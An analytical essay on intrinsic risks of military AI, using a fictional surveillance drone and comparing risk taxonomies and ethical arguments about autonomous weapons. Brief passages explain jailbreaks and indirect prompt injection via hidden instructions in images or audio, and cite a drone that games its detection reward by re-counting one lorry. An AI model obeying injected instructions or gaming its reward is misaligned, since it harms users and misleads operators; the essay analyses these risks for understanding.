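# Safety risks intrinsic to AI systems and how defence organisations handle them

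## How learned AI systems work and where militaries use them

The intrinsic risks of artificial intelligence (AI) arise from the technology itself and remain even when its users have lawful and good intentions. The behaviour of AI systems is hard to predict, their outputs are hard to explain, outsiders can tamper with them, and their errors can affect some people or places more than others. Armed forces face these problems in office software as well as in weapons, because similar programs now run in both.

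AI has no agreed definition. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive that British military AI projects must follow, uses the term for machines doing work that would normally take human intelligence, especially machines that learn from data how to do it. The learning matters most for safety, because much of the practice engineers have built up over decades in checking programs works only when a person wrote the rules.

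### Training

A programmer can write an instruction to sort invoices by date, and a colleague can read it and find any mistake. Writing such rules to tell an army lorry from a delivery lorry in an aerial photograph is nearly impossible, because the computer receives the photograph as a grid of millions of brightness values that change with sunlight, angle, dust and paint. The UK Ministry of Defence considers it a key strength of AI that it can perform where the range of possible inputs is too large and complex for conventional software.

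A model replaces the written rules with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. Developers collect examples, in this case photographs that people have labelled "army" or "civilian", and choose an objective, a formula that measures how wrong the model's answers are. A common objective gives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 90 per cent and about 2.3 when it is 10 per cent. The parameters usually start as random numbers, so the first answers are worthless. After each batch of examples, an algorithm works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the average penalty, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ stands for all the parameters, L is the average penalty, ∇L is its slope with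 respect to each parameter, and η scales the step. Developers repeat this until the penalty stops falling by a useful amount, then normally freeze the parameters.

Most current models are neural networks, in which the parameters (or "weights") set the strength of connections between layers of simple calculating units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how early layers of an image model can come to respond to edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces or objects. Nobody specifies these features. They arise only because they lower the penalty. For example, if most of the army lorries in the training photographs stand on sand, responding to sand also lowers the penalty.

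Machine learning differs from conventional software in how well engineers can trace requirements. In a conventional project, they start from what the whole system must do, derive what the software must do and then how it will do it, and then write the code. They can trace these steps in both directions. The UK Ministry of Defence observes that with machine learning, the chain often breaks at the level of "how". "Label armoured vehicles as military" is still a requirement, but no line of code corresponds to it that an inspector could check. An engineer can print out every parameter of the model, but the printout is nearly useless for checking the requirement.

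The contrast has limits, because large hand-written programs are also too large for any one person to follow, and a model always runs inside a good deal of ordinary code. Below, "model" means the trained program alone, and "AI system" means the model together with the sensors, hardware, interfaces and other software around it.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. If the only labels are "army" and "civilian", it will score even a photograph of a cow as some mixture of the two.

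A large language model takes text and returns text (many current ones also accept images). Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of writing. They then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions. In use, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI, argues that everything such a model writes is therefore fabrication, though much of it also happens to be true. That seems too strong for models whose later training rewards correct answers. But intelligence officers do need to know that a model's false sentences are as fluent as its true ones.

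An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps. Today it is usually built around a language model running in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a database search, then the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Small error rates compound over many steps. If each step succeeds 99 times in 100 and nothing catches the failures, a fifty-step task succeeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Agents can sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, which improves those odds. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that people have less chance to intervene before an agent's failure does damage.

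### Military uses

Most American military personnel who knowingly use AI probably do so at a desk. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial language models, opened in December 2025. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quotes a senior official as saying that 1.7 million of 3 million personnel used the portal, and that about half a million of those users turned to generative AI nearly every day. Staff had also built 100,000 agents on it. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher official count. The work is mostly clerical, but it can be sensitive. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes a trial of AI in the department's classification procedures. These tools all use learned models, except perhaps the classification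 tool, whose workings are not public.

Logistics involves a wider mix of learned and conventional software, and plans are ahead of practice. *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the head of US Transportation Command told a conference in September 2026 that AI could randomise supply routes and predict demand, but conceded that data were scarce and some of the synthetic data flawed. The US Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre of operations, according to *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (Hlad, 2026). Learned models are well suited to predicting when an aircraft part will fail, and the US Air Force already has a system for this. Choosing a route may need only conventional optimisation, in which a program searches for the best route under rules that people wrote.

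Intelligence analysts use learned models to sift data. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir, which combines data from satellites, radars and social media. Image models detect and track vehicles and buildings, and language models search text for names and places. The alerts follow rules that users define, so the product contains both learned and rule-based software. Another company, Primer, sells a system that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, then translates and summarises it. These descriptions come largely from the companies' marketing, and outsiders have few ways to check them.

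Decision-support systems give people information or recommendations and do not act by themselves. Militaries have used them since the 1970s, at first with hand-built decision trees and increasingly with models trained on data. The best known is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which fuses intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that its user base doubled from about 50,000 after the American campaign against Iran began in 2026. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The official has reason to praise the system, and the figure does not show how many of the targets were the right ones. Israel's Lavender plays a more direct part in choosing targets. It scores people on phone records, social media connections and changes of address, and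 ranks them as possible targets, according to Wood and colleagues' summary of reporting based mainly on interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human input at the time, are older than the current wave of AI. Anti-radar missiles such as the Israeli Harpy home in on radar signals without a learned model. Newer weapons often use one. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile trained its target-recognition model on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues note that this is under ten hours of footage at cinema speed and ask whether it can be enough. Running time is a poor measure, since 800,000 well-chosen stills contain far more variety than ten hours of continuous film, but we cannot tell from the number of frames alone how varied they were. Centaur, software from the German firm Helsing, has flown a Gripen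 fighter in mock combat against a piloted one, with a human on board to supervise. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, here in simulated air battles, and the algorithm shifts the model's parameters towards whatever scored well.

### A fictional surveillance drone

The later arguments use an invented system as an example. An army flies a small, unarmed surveillance drone with a colour camera. A model on board finds vehicles in the video and labels each one "military" or "civilian".

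Its developers trained it on 80,000 photographs, half of military vehicles and half of civilian ones, all taken with the same type of camera over dry, open country during two summers. The military photographs come mostly from the army's own exercises and the civilian ones from public roads nearby. Contractors labelled a vehicle "military" if it was of a type that armies use, or if it visibly carried a weapon or military markings, and "civilian" otherwise. The model therefore learned what military vehicles tend to look like, but the photographs do not show who is driving or for what purpose.

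The model draws a box around each vehicle and gives it a label and a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the image matches that label. An analyst at a ground station receives this output and decides whether to report the vehicle to commanders. The drone is therefore a decision-support system. It does not attack anything itself, but the analyst's report may lead to an attack.

The developers state that the system works on vehicles in full view, in daylight and clear air, over dry and open country, at heights of 500 to 1,500 metres. Engineers call this statement of intended conditions an operational design domain, a term that came into use with driverless cars. The UK Ministry of Defence defines the approved domain as the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance. When its staff buy a civilian robot or vehicle, they must also identify the "military delta", the gap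 between the possibly benign conditions it was designed for and those of military use.

Such limits are needed because a model may perform poorly in conditions that its training data did not cover. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that was trained mostly on desert terrain and may struggle in jungle. The drone's model might also struggle over a forest or a snowfield, but nothing in the model prevents its use there, and it would still return labels and scores. A written domain can also include conditions that are missing from the training data. For example, "daylight" includes the long shadows of early morning, which the data will not cover if the photographers only flew at noon.

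### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers use some everyday words in a narrow sense. Harm is injury or damage, and a hazard is a condition that could lead to it. Likelihood is how probable the harm is over a stated period or number of uses, and risk combines likelihood with the severity of the harm. If the drone labels a family's van "military", the label is a hazard, and the family's death in an air strike would be the harm. A "civilian" label on a tank is also a hazard, mainly to the army's own soldiers.

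An invented example shows why the two need separate names. Suppose the drone films 1,000 civilian vehicles a week and the model wrongly labels 2 per cent of them, or 20, as military. If the analyst catches nine in ten of these errors, two go on to commanders. If one in ten of those reports leads to a strike, there are 0.2 wrongful strikes a week, or about ten a year. If the analyst catches only half the errors, there are about fifty a year. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, so accuracy alone does not measure risk.

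The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. Many organisations prefer a grid of categories, partly because multiplying makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths equal to one certain death, which few people responsible for a weapon would accept.

Engineers also distinguish safety risks, where a system causes harm by failing without anyone intending it, from security risks, where someone deliberately makes it fail, misbehave or leak information. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) illustrates the difference with a method from computer networks. A sender computes a short check value from a message and attaches it. If noise on the line alters the message, the value no longer matches and the receiver detects the error. But an attacker who alters the message can also compute and attach a new value that matches, so the receiver does not detect the change.

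Engineers can estimate the rate of accidental failures by counting them, as long as conditions stay similar, but that rate also stops being reliable once an opponent can cause failures deliberately. Suppose that one paint pattern in a million makes the drone's model mistake a tank for a farm vehicle. The pattern would rarely appear by accident, but an enemy who found it could paint it on every tank.

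Safety and security use different methods, but failures in either can have the same consequences. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) points out that a successful attack can produce the behaviour that safety work aims to prevent, and that measures that reduce accidents may still fail under attack. The UK Ministry of Defence treats safety and security separately for much the same reasons, but it requires a single hazard analysis to cover both, because a false label puts a van full of civilians in equal danger whether the error is accidental or caused by an enemy.

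## Which risks come from the technology itself

If a drone's AI model mistakes a van for an army vehicle, the people inside are in danger even when everyone who built and operates the drone means well. Other dangers arise only when someone intends harm. These risks need different remedies, because engineers can retrain a model that misidentifies vans, but retraining does nothing about a commander who wants to hurt civilians.

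An intrinsic risk arises from how developers build an AI system and how that system works, and it remains even when users have lawful and good intentions.

The test for intentions is whether the danger would disappear if the same system were used by people who obey the law and want to avoid needless harm. If it would, the danger is misuse, which is harm someone causes by using a working system for a harmful purpose. For example, a commander might send the surveillance drone to follow political opponents' cars. The model may label every car correctly, and replacing the commander would end the danger without any change to the software.

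The test for construction is whether the risk would change if a different model, or none at all, did the same job. A soldier with a rifle can shoot down the drone however honourable its operators are, but could equally shoot down a drone with no model on board, so that danger has nothing to do with AI. The false label passes both tests, because the model can produce it even when the operators mean well, and different training photographs would make it more or less common.

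"Users" here are the people who operate the system or act on its output. They do not include an enemy soldier who uses paint to fool the system or a contractor who sells falsified training data. A tired or badly trained analyst still counts as a well-intentioned user. Engineers can often make a risk much smaller even when it is intrinsic.

### The UNIDIR taxonomy

*AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), groups AI risks into two clusters: risks of the technology itself, and risks that the technology poses to global security. Puscas drew up this taxonomy to prepare talks on confidence-building measures, the steps that states take to reduce mistrust and avoid accidental conflict.

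The technology cluster begins with safety risks. Some come from brittleness, when a system works well in familiar conditions but fails sharply outside them. Others come from poor specification, when developers fail to convey to the system what they want. Puscas gives the example of a system that is rewarded for each military lorry it detects and learns to circle over a small area, detecting the same lorry repeatedly.

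Cybersecurity risks come from deliberate attacks, which Puscas classifies the way security engineers classify attacks on ordinary computers. Confidentiality attacks extract information about a model or its training data, integrity attacks change what it learns or outputs, and availability attacks slow or stop it. The last group of risks comes from human–machine interaction. People may trust a system too much or too little, or cannot understand its display, which can lead to an accident even when the system works as its designers intended.

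Puscas lists miscalculation, escalation and proliferation as risks to global security. Leaders miscalculate when they act on a wrong reading of an opponent or a battlefield, perhaps because a forecasting tool or a language model gave them a poor summary. A conflict escalates when it grows in scope or intensity. Proliferation covers the spread of AI-enabled weapons and the use of AI to develop other weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.

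A single event can involve both clusters of risk. In Puscas's hypothetical scenario, a reconnaissance drone is patrolling near a contested border when its vision system fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and villages. The drone strays into the neighbouring country's airspace at a tense moment, and the neighbour may mistake this for an attack. The navigation failure is a safety risk, and an armed response would be escalation.

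The two clusters do not correspond to intrinsic risk and misuse. The global security cluster includes both a group using AI to design a weapon of mass destruction, which is misuse, and escalation, which can result from honest use. Puscas also sometimes uses "misuse" to mean the honest mishandling of a system, a sense common among engineers who study human operators. Here, misuse always involves a harmful purpose.

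Unpredictability and tampering fit clearly into this taxonomy, but unexplainability and bias do not. Puscas discusses unexplainability under human–machine interaction, because it undermines trust and makes a compromised system harder to diagnose. Bias has no category of its own. It comes up as an accidental result of how people select data and design models, and again under miscalculation, because biased data can give commanders a false picture of an adversary. This is defensible in a taxonomy of dangers to peace, but an engineer who used its headings as a checklist could easily overlook bias.

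### Other ways of sorting

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed three categories of military AI risk in 2020, which Puscas summarises as ethical and legal, operational, and strategic. The categories group risks by the kind of problem they cause. Unreliable behaviour, opaque outputs and hacking count as operational, while discrimination from biased data counts as ethical. This division seems too neat, because biased data can also cause operational problems. If the drone's model made most of its mistakes on the lorries of one region, the people living there would have a grievance, and the patrols sent there would have the worst information.

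Other researchers sort risks by when they arise. In *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a briefing paper from Britain's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security and Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) distinguish three stages: design, training and testing; immediate deployment and use; and longer-term deployment and spread through society. They want governments to tackle each risk close to its source, because doing so is less likely to hinder useful innovation. This is difficult when a risk starts in one stage but becomes visible in another. For example, the drone's model acquires its weakness over snow during training, when the developers leave snow out of the photographs, but nobody sees an error until winter.

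The largest collection of such schemes is at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathers published taxonomies into one database and codes every risk in them by cause. The codes cover whether a human or an AI system causes the risk ("entity"), whether whoever was pursuing the goal expected the outcome ("intent"), and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment ("timing"). A second taxonomy sorts the same risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The latest version, announced in December 2025, added nine frameworks and brought the total to more than 1,700 risks (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

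Figures from the previous version, which covered 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies, show that the question of cause is unsettled. The coders recorded each risk as its source presented it. They attributed 41 per cent to AI systems and 39 per cent to humans, with the rest unclear or due to something else. They classed 34 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional, and the sources did not make the intention clear for the remaining 31 per cent.

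Intention is also hard to establish after a real failure. If wrongly labelled photographs turn up in the drone's training data, the contractor may have been careless or bribed, and the resulting model is the same in both cases. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless divided their 2019 list of machine-learning failures mainly by intention. The unintended failures, as Puscas reproduces them, include badly chosen rewards, harmful side effects, and distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use. The intended failures are attacks. The division helps investigators decide whether to involve engineers or the police, but they can apply it only once they know what happened.

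The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts with the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as being reliable, secure and explainable, and defines a risk as anything that threatens one of them. This is convenient for a buyer, who can turn each quality into a requirement.

The table shows where the four risks fall in each scheme. The lifecycle entries apply the definitions of the three stages to each risk.

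| Scheme | Unpredictability | Unexplainability | Tampering | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR | Safety | Human–machine interaction | Cybersecurity | No category; arises with data and miscalculation |
| RAND | Operational | Operational | Operational | Ethical and legal |
| Lifecycle | Begins in training, appears in use | Design and training | Training (poisoned data) or use (altered inputs) | Begins in training, appears in use |
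| MIT domains | Lack of capability or robustness | Lack of transparency or interpretability | Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Discrimination; unequal performance across groups |
| NIST | Valid and reliable; safe | Explainable and interpretable | Secure and resilient | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Kumar and colleagues | Unintended failures | No entry | Intended failures | No entry |

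Bias is the risk classified least consistently, partly because the word has a narrow and a wide sense. The MIT subdomains use the narrow sense, which concerns groups of people. In the wide sense, bias is any systematic error that falls more heavily on some groups, places or kinds of case, such as a model performing worse over snow than over sand. MIT's coders would classify that error under robustness.

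### Attackers, users and opposing systems

Tampering needs an attacker, so it does not fit neatly among the intrinsic risks. A survey of language models by Wang and colleagues, which the MIT AI Risk Repository added to its frameworks in December 2025, separates "inherent" risks, such as invented facts, from "malicious use". It classes jailbreaking, or wording a request to get past a model's safeguards, as malicious use.

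Puscas gives good reason to count some security weaknesses as risks of the technology itself, because they come from characteristics that AI models share and not from defects in a particular product. Developers cannot always patch these weaknesses as they would in ordinary software, and often have to retrain the model. A defence against one attack may also leave the model open to another.

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections both work because a language model follows instructions it should have ignored. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, while in an indirect prompt injection the attacker hides instructions in something like an image or a sound clip, and the victim is a user who innocently asks the model about it. By the definition above, the hidden instruction is an intrinsic risk because it threatens even well-intentioned users. A jailbreak by someone who wants help with a bomb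 is misuse, but it exploits the same intrinsic weakness. It therefore seems best to classify weaknesses by where they come from, and to consider who did what when examining particular incidents.

The test for construction excludes ordinary crime and trickery. A thief who steals an analyst's password and alters the reports could do the same to any database. Puscas also imagines a rogue actor who paints military insignia on civilian buses so that an armed drone mistakes them for targets. This is a closer case, but the insignia might fool people too. The fictional surveillance drone would even be applying its contractors' labelling rule, which counted military markings as a sign of a military vehicle. The paint pattern that disguises a tank as a farm vehicle does belong in the category, because it wouldn't fool a human observer and works only because of what the model learned.

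Over-reliance occurs when a user accepts a machine's output without enough checking. It is not misuse, because the user means well, but it is less clear how much of the risk comes from the machine. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three people. Patriot did not depend on a learned model, but its crews faced the same problem as users of learned models. They had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, the displays were confusing and their training was inadequate. Puscas attributes the deaths to a mixture of such factors, "though not to a failure of the system itself", which is hard to reconcile with a fault Puscas reports a page later. Operational training had already revealed that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which is surely a failure of the system, but nobody corrected the fault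 or warned the crews about it.

Over-reliance on an AI system is partly intrinsic, because the system includes its interface. A confusing display or a ten-second time limit is part of the system, unlike a crew's poor training. Over-reliance causes harm only when there is also some other fault, since an analyst who accepts a label without checking it harms nobody if the label is correct.

Escalation can occur even when neither side's system has a fault. Puscas points out that an AI system that is working properly may still act quite differently from how a commander would have, and that autonomous weapons could speed up a conflict until people can no longer manage it.

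In an invented example, two armies each let software decide how many patrol drones to send to a shared border. Army A's software sends 1.2 drones for every drone it detects from Army B, and B's sends 0.9 for every drone it detects from A. Each full exchange multiplies A's patrol by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so ten drones become about 47 after twenty exchanges. If B's figure were 0.8, the multiplier would be 0.96, and A's patrol would shrink to between four and five drones after the same number of exchanges. Either way, both programs do what their owners specified. Army A cannot tell which outcome to expect by testing only its own software, because the outcome depends on the product of the two figures and A knows only its own.

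Two human headquarters with the same standing orders could get into the same spiral, but it would probably take days, and Puscas notes that human leaders at moments of high tension have more often than not looked for a way out. The software adds speed and rigidity, but the escalation grows because the two sides' systems react to each other, so it is best treated as a strategic risk. If a system sets off the spiral by mistaking a weather balloon for a bomber, the mistake is an intrinsic risk and the escalation is its consequence. The MIT taxonomy defines intrinsic risk more broadly. Slattery and colleagues place risks from interacting AI systems in the domain of system safety, failures and limitations, although only 5 per cent of the documents they had collected by early 2025 discussed such risks.

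### Whether a risk can exist apart from a use

A more basic objection is that the category of intrinsic risk is confused, because risk comes from using a model for some purpose, not from the model itself. A model stored on a disk hurts nobody, and both the likelihood and the severity of harm depend on what people do with the system. In the earlier calculation for the surveillance drone, wrongful strikes multiplied when the analyst caught fewer errors, although the model stayed the same.

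Part of a risk can reasonably be said to come from the technology, although the objection is right about the risk's size. For a system that labels vehicles, the expected harm per week can be written as *n* × *e* × *h*, where *n* is the number of vehicles it processes, *e* is the share it labels wrongly and *h* is the average harm that follows from a wrong label. Only people's choices make *h* large or small. It is large if the system's reports lead to air strikes and tiny if a transport ministry uses the same model to count traffic. But *e* depends on the model. If engineers halve *e*, they halve the expected harm in both uses, even if they know nothing about either.

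Wood and colleagues make much the same distinction in a footnote to *Stop Saying "AI"*. They write that a system that only processes intelligence and one that nominates targets may make exactly the same mistakes, and that the scale of the problem differs only because one system's outputs matter more.

The separation is imperfect because *e* also depends on conditions. The drone's model might mislabel 2 per cent of civilian vehicles over dry country and 10 per cent over snow, so no single error rate applies everywhere. The model has the same strengths and weaknesses wherever it is used, but a change of use may expose or conceal them.

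Janjeva and colleagues accept that many safety measures must address particular applications, but they argue that others should reduce the likelihood of harm whatever the application, because it may be impossible to foresee all the uses of a general-purpose system. For example, no office could probably have assessed in advance every agent that staff have built on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, but it could examine the few models those agents run on.

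Wood and colleagues argue that "AI" covers too many things for general statements about its risks to be worth much. They base this on a survey of military systems. Face recognition by the American company Clearview AI raises concerns about errors linked to people's appearance. Primer's audio software raises hardly any of those concerns, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. A model that schedules aircraft repairs may have too little data on catastrophic failures, because crashes often destroy the data along with the aircraft. GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool that uses a language model to search policy documents, avoids many of the usual problems of language models because it mostly finds text and writes little.

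They conclude from this that nobody should discuss, criticise or regulate AI in general, in the military or elsewhere. People should instead name the system's purpose and its type, such as "computer vision" or "large language model". They warn that governments may otherwise make unworkable or foolish rules, and a rule written for chatbots could indeed be useless for missiles.

Wood and colleagues' advice is sound for anyone who has to approve a system, but it goes too far as a claim about risks in general. Their examples of the unfamiliar face, the local expression and the crashed aircraft all involve a model that performs badly on cases that were scarce in its training data, even though the three problems look unrelated. They partly concede the point when they allow that some aspects of development and training may matter across several approaches. They also write that swarms of drones will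 raise "any concerns relating to AI as such".

Learned models tend to do worse on cases that their training data lack. This general statement holds for faces, dialects and engines, and testers can use it to decide where to look for failures. It isn't enough for a commander deciding whether to fly a particular drone tomorrow. Someone also has to measure how often that drone's model mislabels civilian vans over snow, and find out what the army will do with the labels. Nor does the statement apply to an anti-radar missile without a learned model, though the missile may be dangerous in other ways. "Learned models" is therefore usually a better subject for such statements than "AI".

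### What a taxonomy is good for

A taxonomy can help people notice risks they have left out, though it cannot measure those risks. Slattery and colleagues found that the documents in their collection covered eight of the 24 subdomains on average, and that even the broadest covered only 19. An organisation that adopts a single published list will probably miss the risks that list omits.

A shared set of categories also makes it easier to compare large numbers of documents. In April 2026, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reported that researchers had sorted more than 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents by the risks they cover, among other things. Such counts measure how much attention each risk receives. In the earlier MIT database, lack of transparency accounted for 3 per cent of the risks and toxic content for 8 per cent, but that does not mean a targeting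 officer should worry more about toxic content than about a recommendation nobody can explain.

Which scheme to use depends on the job. Lifecycle stages help a manager decide when to step in, and a division by intention helps decide who should respond. Puscas's headings would suit the army with the surveillance drone fairly well. Under brittleness, its engineers would consider snow; under integrity attacks, painted tanks; and under confidentiality attacks, what an enemy could learn from a drone that crashed intact. They would consider the analyst at the ground station under human–machine interaction, and the nearest border under escalation. They would need to add a heading from MIT or NIST to cover the region whose lorries the model keeps getting wrong.

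## How safety risks differ from ethical concerns

An army can answer some objections to an AI system by making it work better, but others would remain even if the system always did exactly what its specification requires. The objections that would disappear concern safety, or security where an enemy would have caused the failure. Those that would remain concern the job people have given the system, or the decision to give that job to a machine. "Ethical concern" below means an objection of this second kind, although preventing accidents is a moral duty too.

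### Four cases

If the fictional surveillance drone labels a family's van "military", that is a safety concern, because the objection would disappear if the model had labelled the van correctly. A farmer who drives an old army lorry is a harder case. The contractors labelled vehicles by type, so "military" is correct under their rule, yet the farmer is in as much danger as the family. "Specification" therefore has to mean what the army actually wanted, which was to find enemy vehicles, rather than the contractors' rule. Labelling the farmer's lorry "military" is then also a safety failure, caused by the rule.

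Many people would object to an autonomous weapon choosing whom to kill even if it attacked only enemy fighters whom the law allows it to attack and never hurt a bystander. This example is artificial, however, because the law of armed conflict forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and experienced commanders can disagree about what is excessive. Nobody can write a complete specification for that judgement, so for many real attacks it is unclear what it would mean for a weapon to behave "exactly as specified".

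The difference is clearer with lawful mass surveillance. A government might legally buy records of where people go and what they read online, then use software to combine them into an accurate profile of every citizen. The ethical objection would remain even though the software works, and it would grow stronger as the software improved, because a more accurate profile exposes more of a person's life.

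The last case is a model that is accurate overall but worse for one group. Suppose one in ten of the civilian vehicles the drone films comes from one region, and the model mislabels 11 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 per cent. If the army's contract allows 2 per cent overall, the model meets its specification, but the people of the region still have a grievance. If the contract allows at most 2 per cent in every region, the same model is faulty and the supplier has to fix it. Whoever drafts the contract therefore decides whether the disparity counts as a fault, and has to choose among several competing measures of fairness.

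### Objections to a perfect weapon

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not hold the power of life and death over people because they have neither morality nor mortality. The campaign page *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that algorithms cannot understand the value of a human life, so they should not decide who lives and who dies. The underlying idea is that even a legitimate target is owed some recognition as a person, and a weapon that matches sensor readings to a pattern cannot give that recognition, even when the match is accurate.

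One reply is that much of modern war already lacks this recognition. Gunners who shell a map reference never see the people there. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that an autonomous weapon offends a victim's dignity no more than a crewed bomber does. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a person at least chose the map reference and could have refused. But if a perfect weapon would kill fewer bystanders than soldiers do, more bystanders die when it isn't used, and they might not think their dignity justifies those deaths. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the policy statement behind the ministry's later AI directive, allows for cases where not using AI would be unethical.

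The dignity argument seems most convincing against weapons that pick out individual people. It is weak when applied to a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles. The ministry uses this kind of example because a crew may be too slow to stop a hypersonic missile. It argues that people can still control such a gun by setting the limits within which it operates.

A related argument concerns motives. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagine a racist who joins a just war in order to kill people of a group he hates, but obeys every rule. Most of us would feel uneasy about sending him, even if he did no more harm than any other soldier. They argue that a machine cannot act for moral reasons at all, so there is something similarly wrong with letting it kill. However, the machine has no reasons rather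 than bad ones, which makes it more like a rifle than like the racist. If the weapon is only a tool, the reasons that matter are those of the commander who uses it, though this reply weakens as commanders leave more of the choice to the weapon.

Another question is who should decide how an army uses AI. Soldiers, elected governments, courts and the companies that build the models all have some claim to make that decision, and the question would remain even if the models worked perfectly.

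### Deaths that nobody could foresee

If an autonomous weapon kills someone wrongly, there may be nobody to blame. Robert Sparrow made this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He holds that an army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He argues that the programmers could not foresee what the weapon would do, the commander did not choose its target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless, so using such weapons is unethical. The campaigners add that, legally, a commander who deploys a weapon to commit a crime is guilty, but convicting an operator for something unforeseeable would be difficult and arguably unfair.

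The argument begins with a safety problem, unpredictability, and ends with a moral objection. A commander who knew that a weapon would attack only lawful targets could answer for the deaths much as for those from a rifle. There is a gap in blame only if the weapon may attack someone it should not. The campaign page warns that some weapons are unpredictable by design, to help them defeat enemy systems. This matters less than it may seem, because a commander needs to foresee whom the weapon will attack but doesn't need to foresee how it will evade defences.

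A weapon's errors can occur at a predictable rate even if nobody can predict each one. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 500 attacks. A commander who orders 1,000 attacks cannot know which will go wrong, but should expect about two to do so and can be held responsible for accepting that risk. A commander can also be held responsible for using the weapon in conditions where nobody has tested it. Sparrow's responsibility gap is therefore real but narrower than it first appears, because it covers only failures that careful testing missed in conditions where the weapon was supposed to work.

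Responsibility can also be spread too thinly, because contractors, testers and commanders may each have contributed a little to an accident. The UK Ministry of Defence wants clear lines of responsibility before anyone uses a system, and tells officials to refuse charge of a system unless they can exercise control in proportion to its risks. This ensures that someone can be questioned after an accident, but that person may not deserve the blame. An officer could end up answering for a fault that a contractor hid.

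The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, so the rule depends entirely on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. They add that even a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under some conditions if its actual impact were negligible.

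### "How", not "what"

Defence documents often mix safety and ethics. The British policy statement of 2022 begins by separating them, treating safety issues as matters of inadvertent harm and ethical issues as matters of whether the use of AI fits the values of the armed forces and society. Under the statement, the ministry's top civil servant remained responsible for safety, while the Second Permanent Secretary took charge of AI policy and its ethical framework.

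But one of the same statement's five ethical principles, reliability, requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". A perfect system would satisfy this principle automatically, so by the test above it is a safety and security requirement. Human-centricity still counts as an ethical principle under that test, because it requires officials to ask whether a system's effects on people justify using it. The other three principles (responsibility, understanding, and bias and harm mitigation) combine both kinds of requirement. The 2024 directive, JSP 936, reflects this overlap by describing the principles as driving safe adoption in many respects, "but not all".

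The directive's cover note also states that whether a system complies with policy and ethical principles depends on how it does something, not on what it does. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that developers can make a given concept acceptable by changing the system, or the arrangements around it, to ensure meaningful human control.

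The 2022 statement had explained this attitude by comparing AI to electricity. People planning a major system decide what they want and deal with electricity's dangers in design and use, rather than first debating whether electricity makes the system irresponsible. The ministry feared that early limits on AI would be arbitrary and soon out of date.

This is sensible advice for the surveillance drone. Labelling vehicles may be acceptable in good light with an alert analyst, but reckless over snow with nobody checking. However, the electricity comparison holds only if the aim is acceptable and the doubt is about the means. Someone who objects to profiling every citizen will still object if the method improves.

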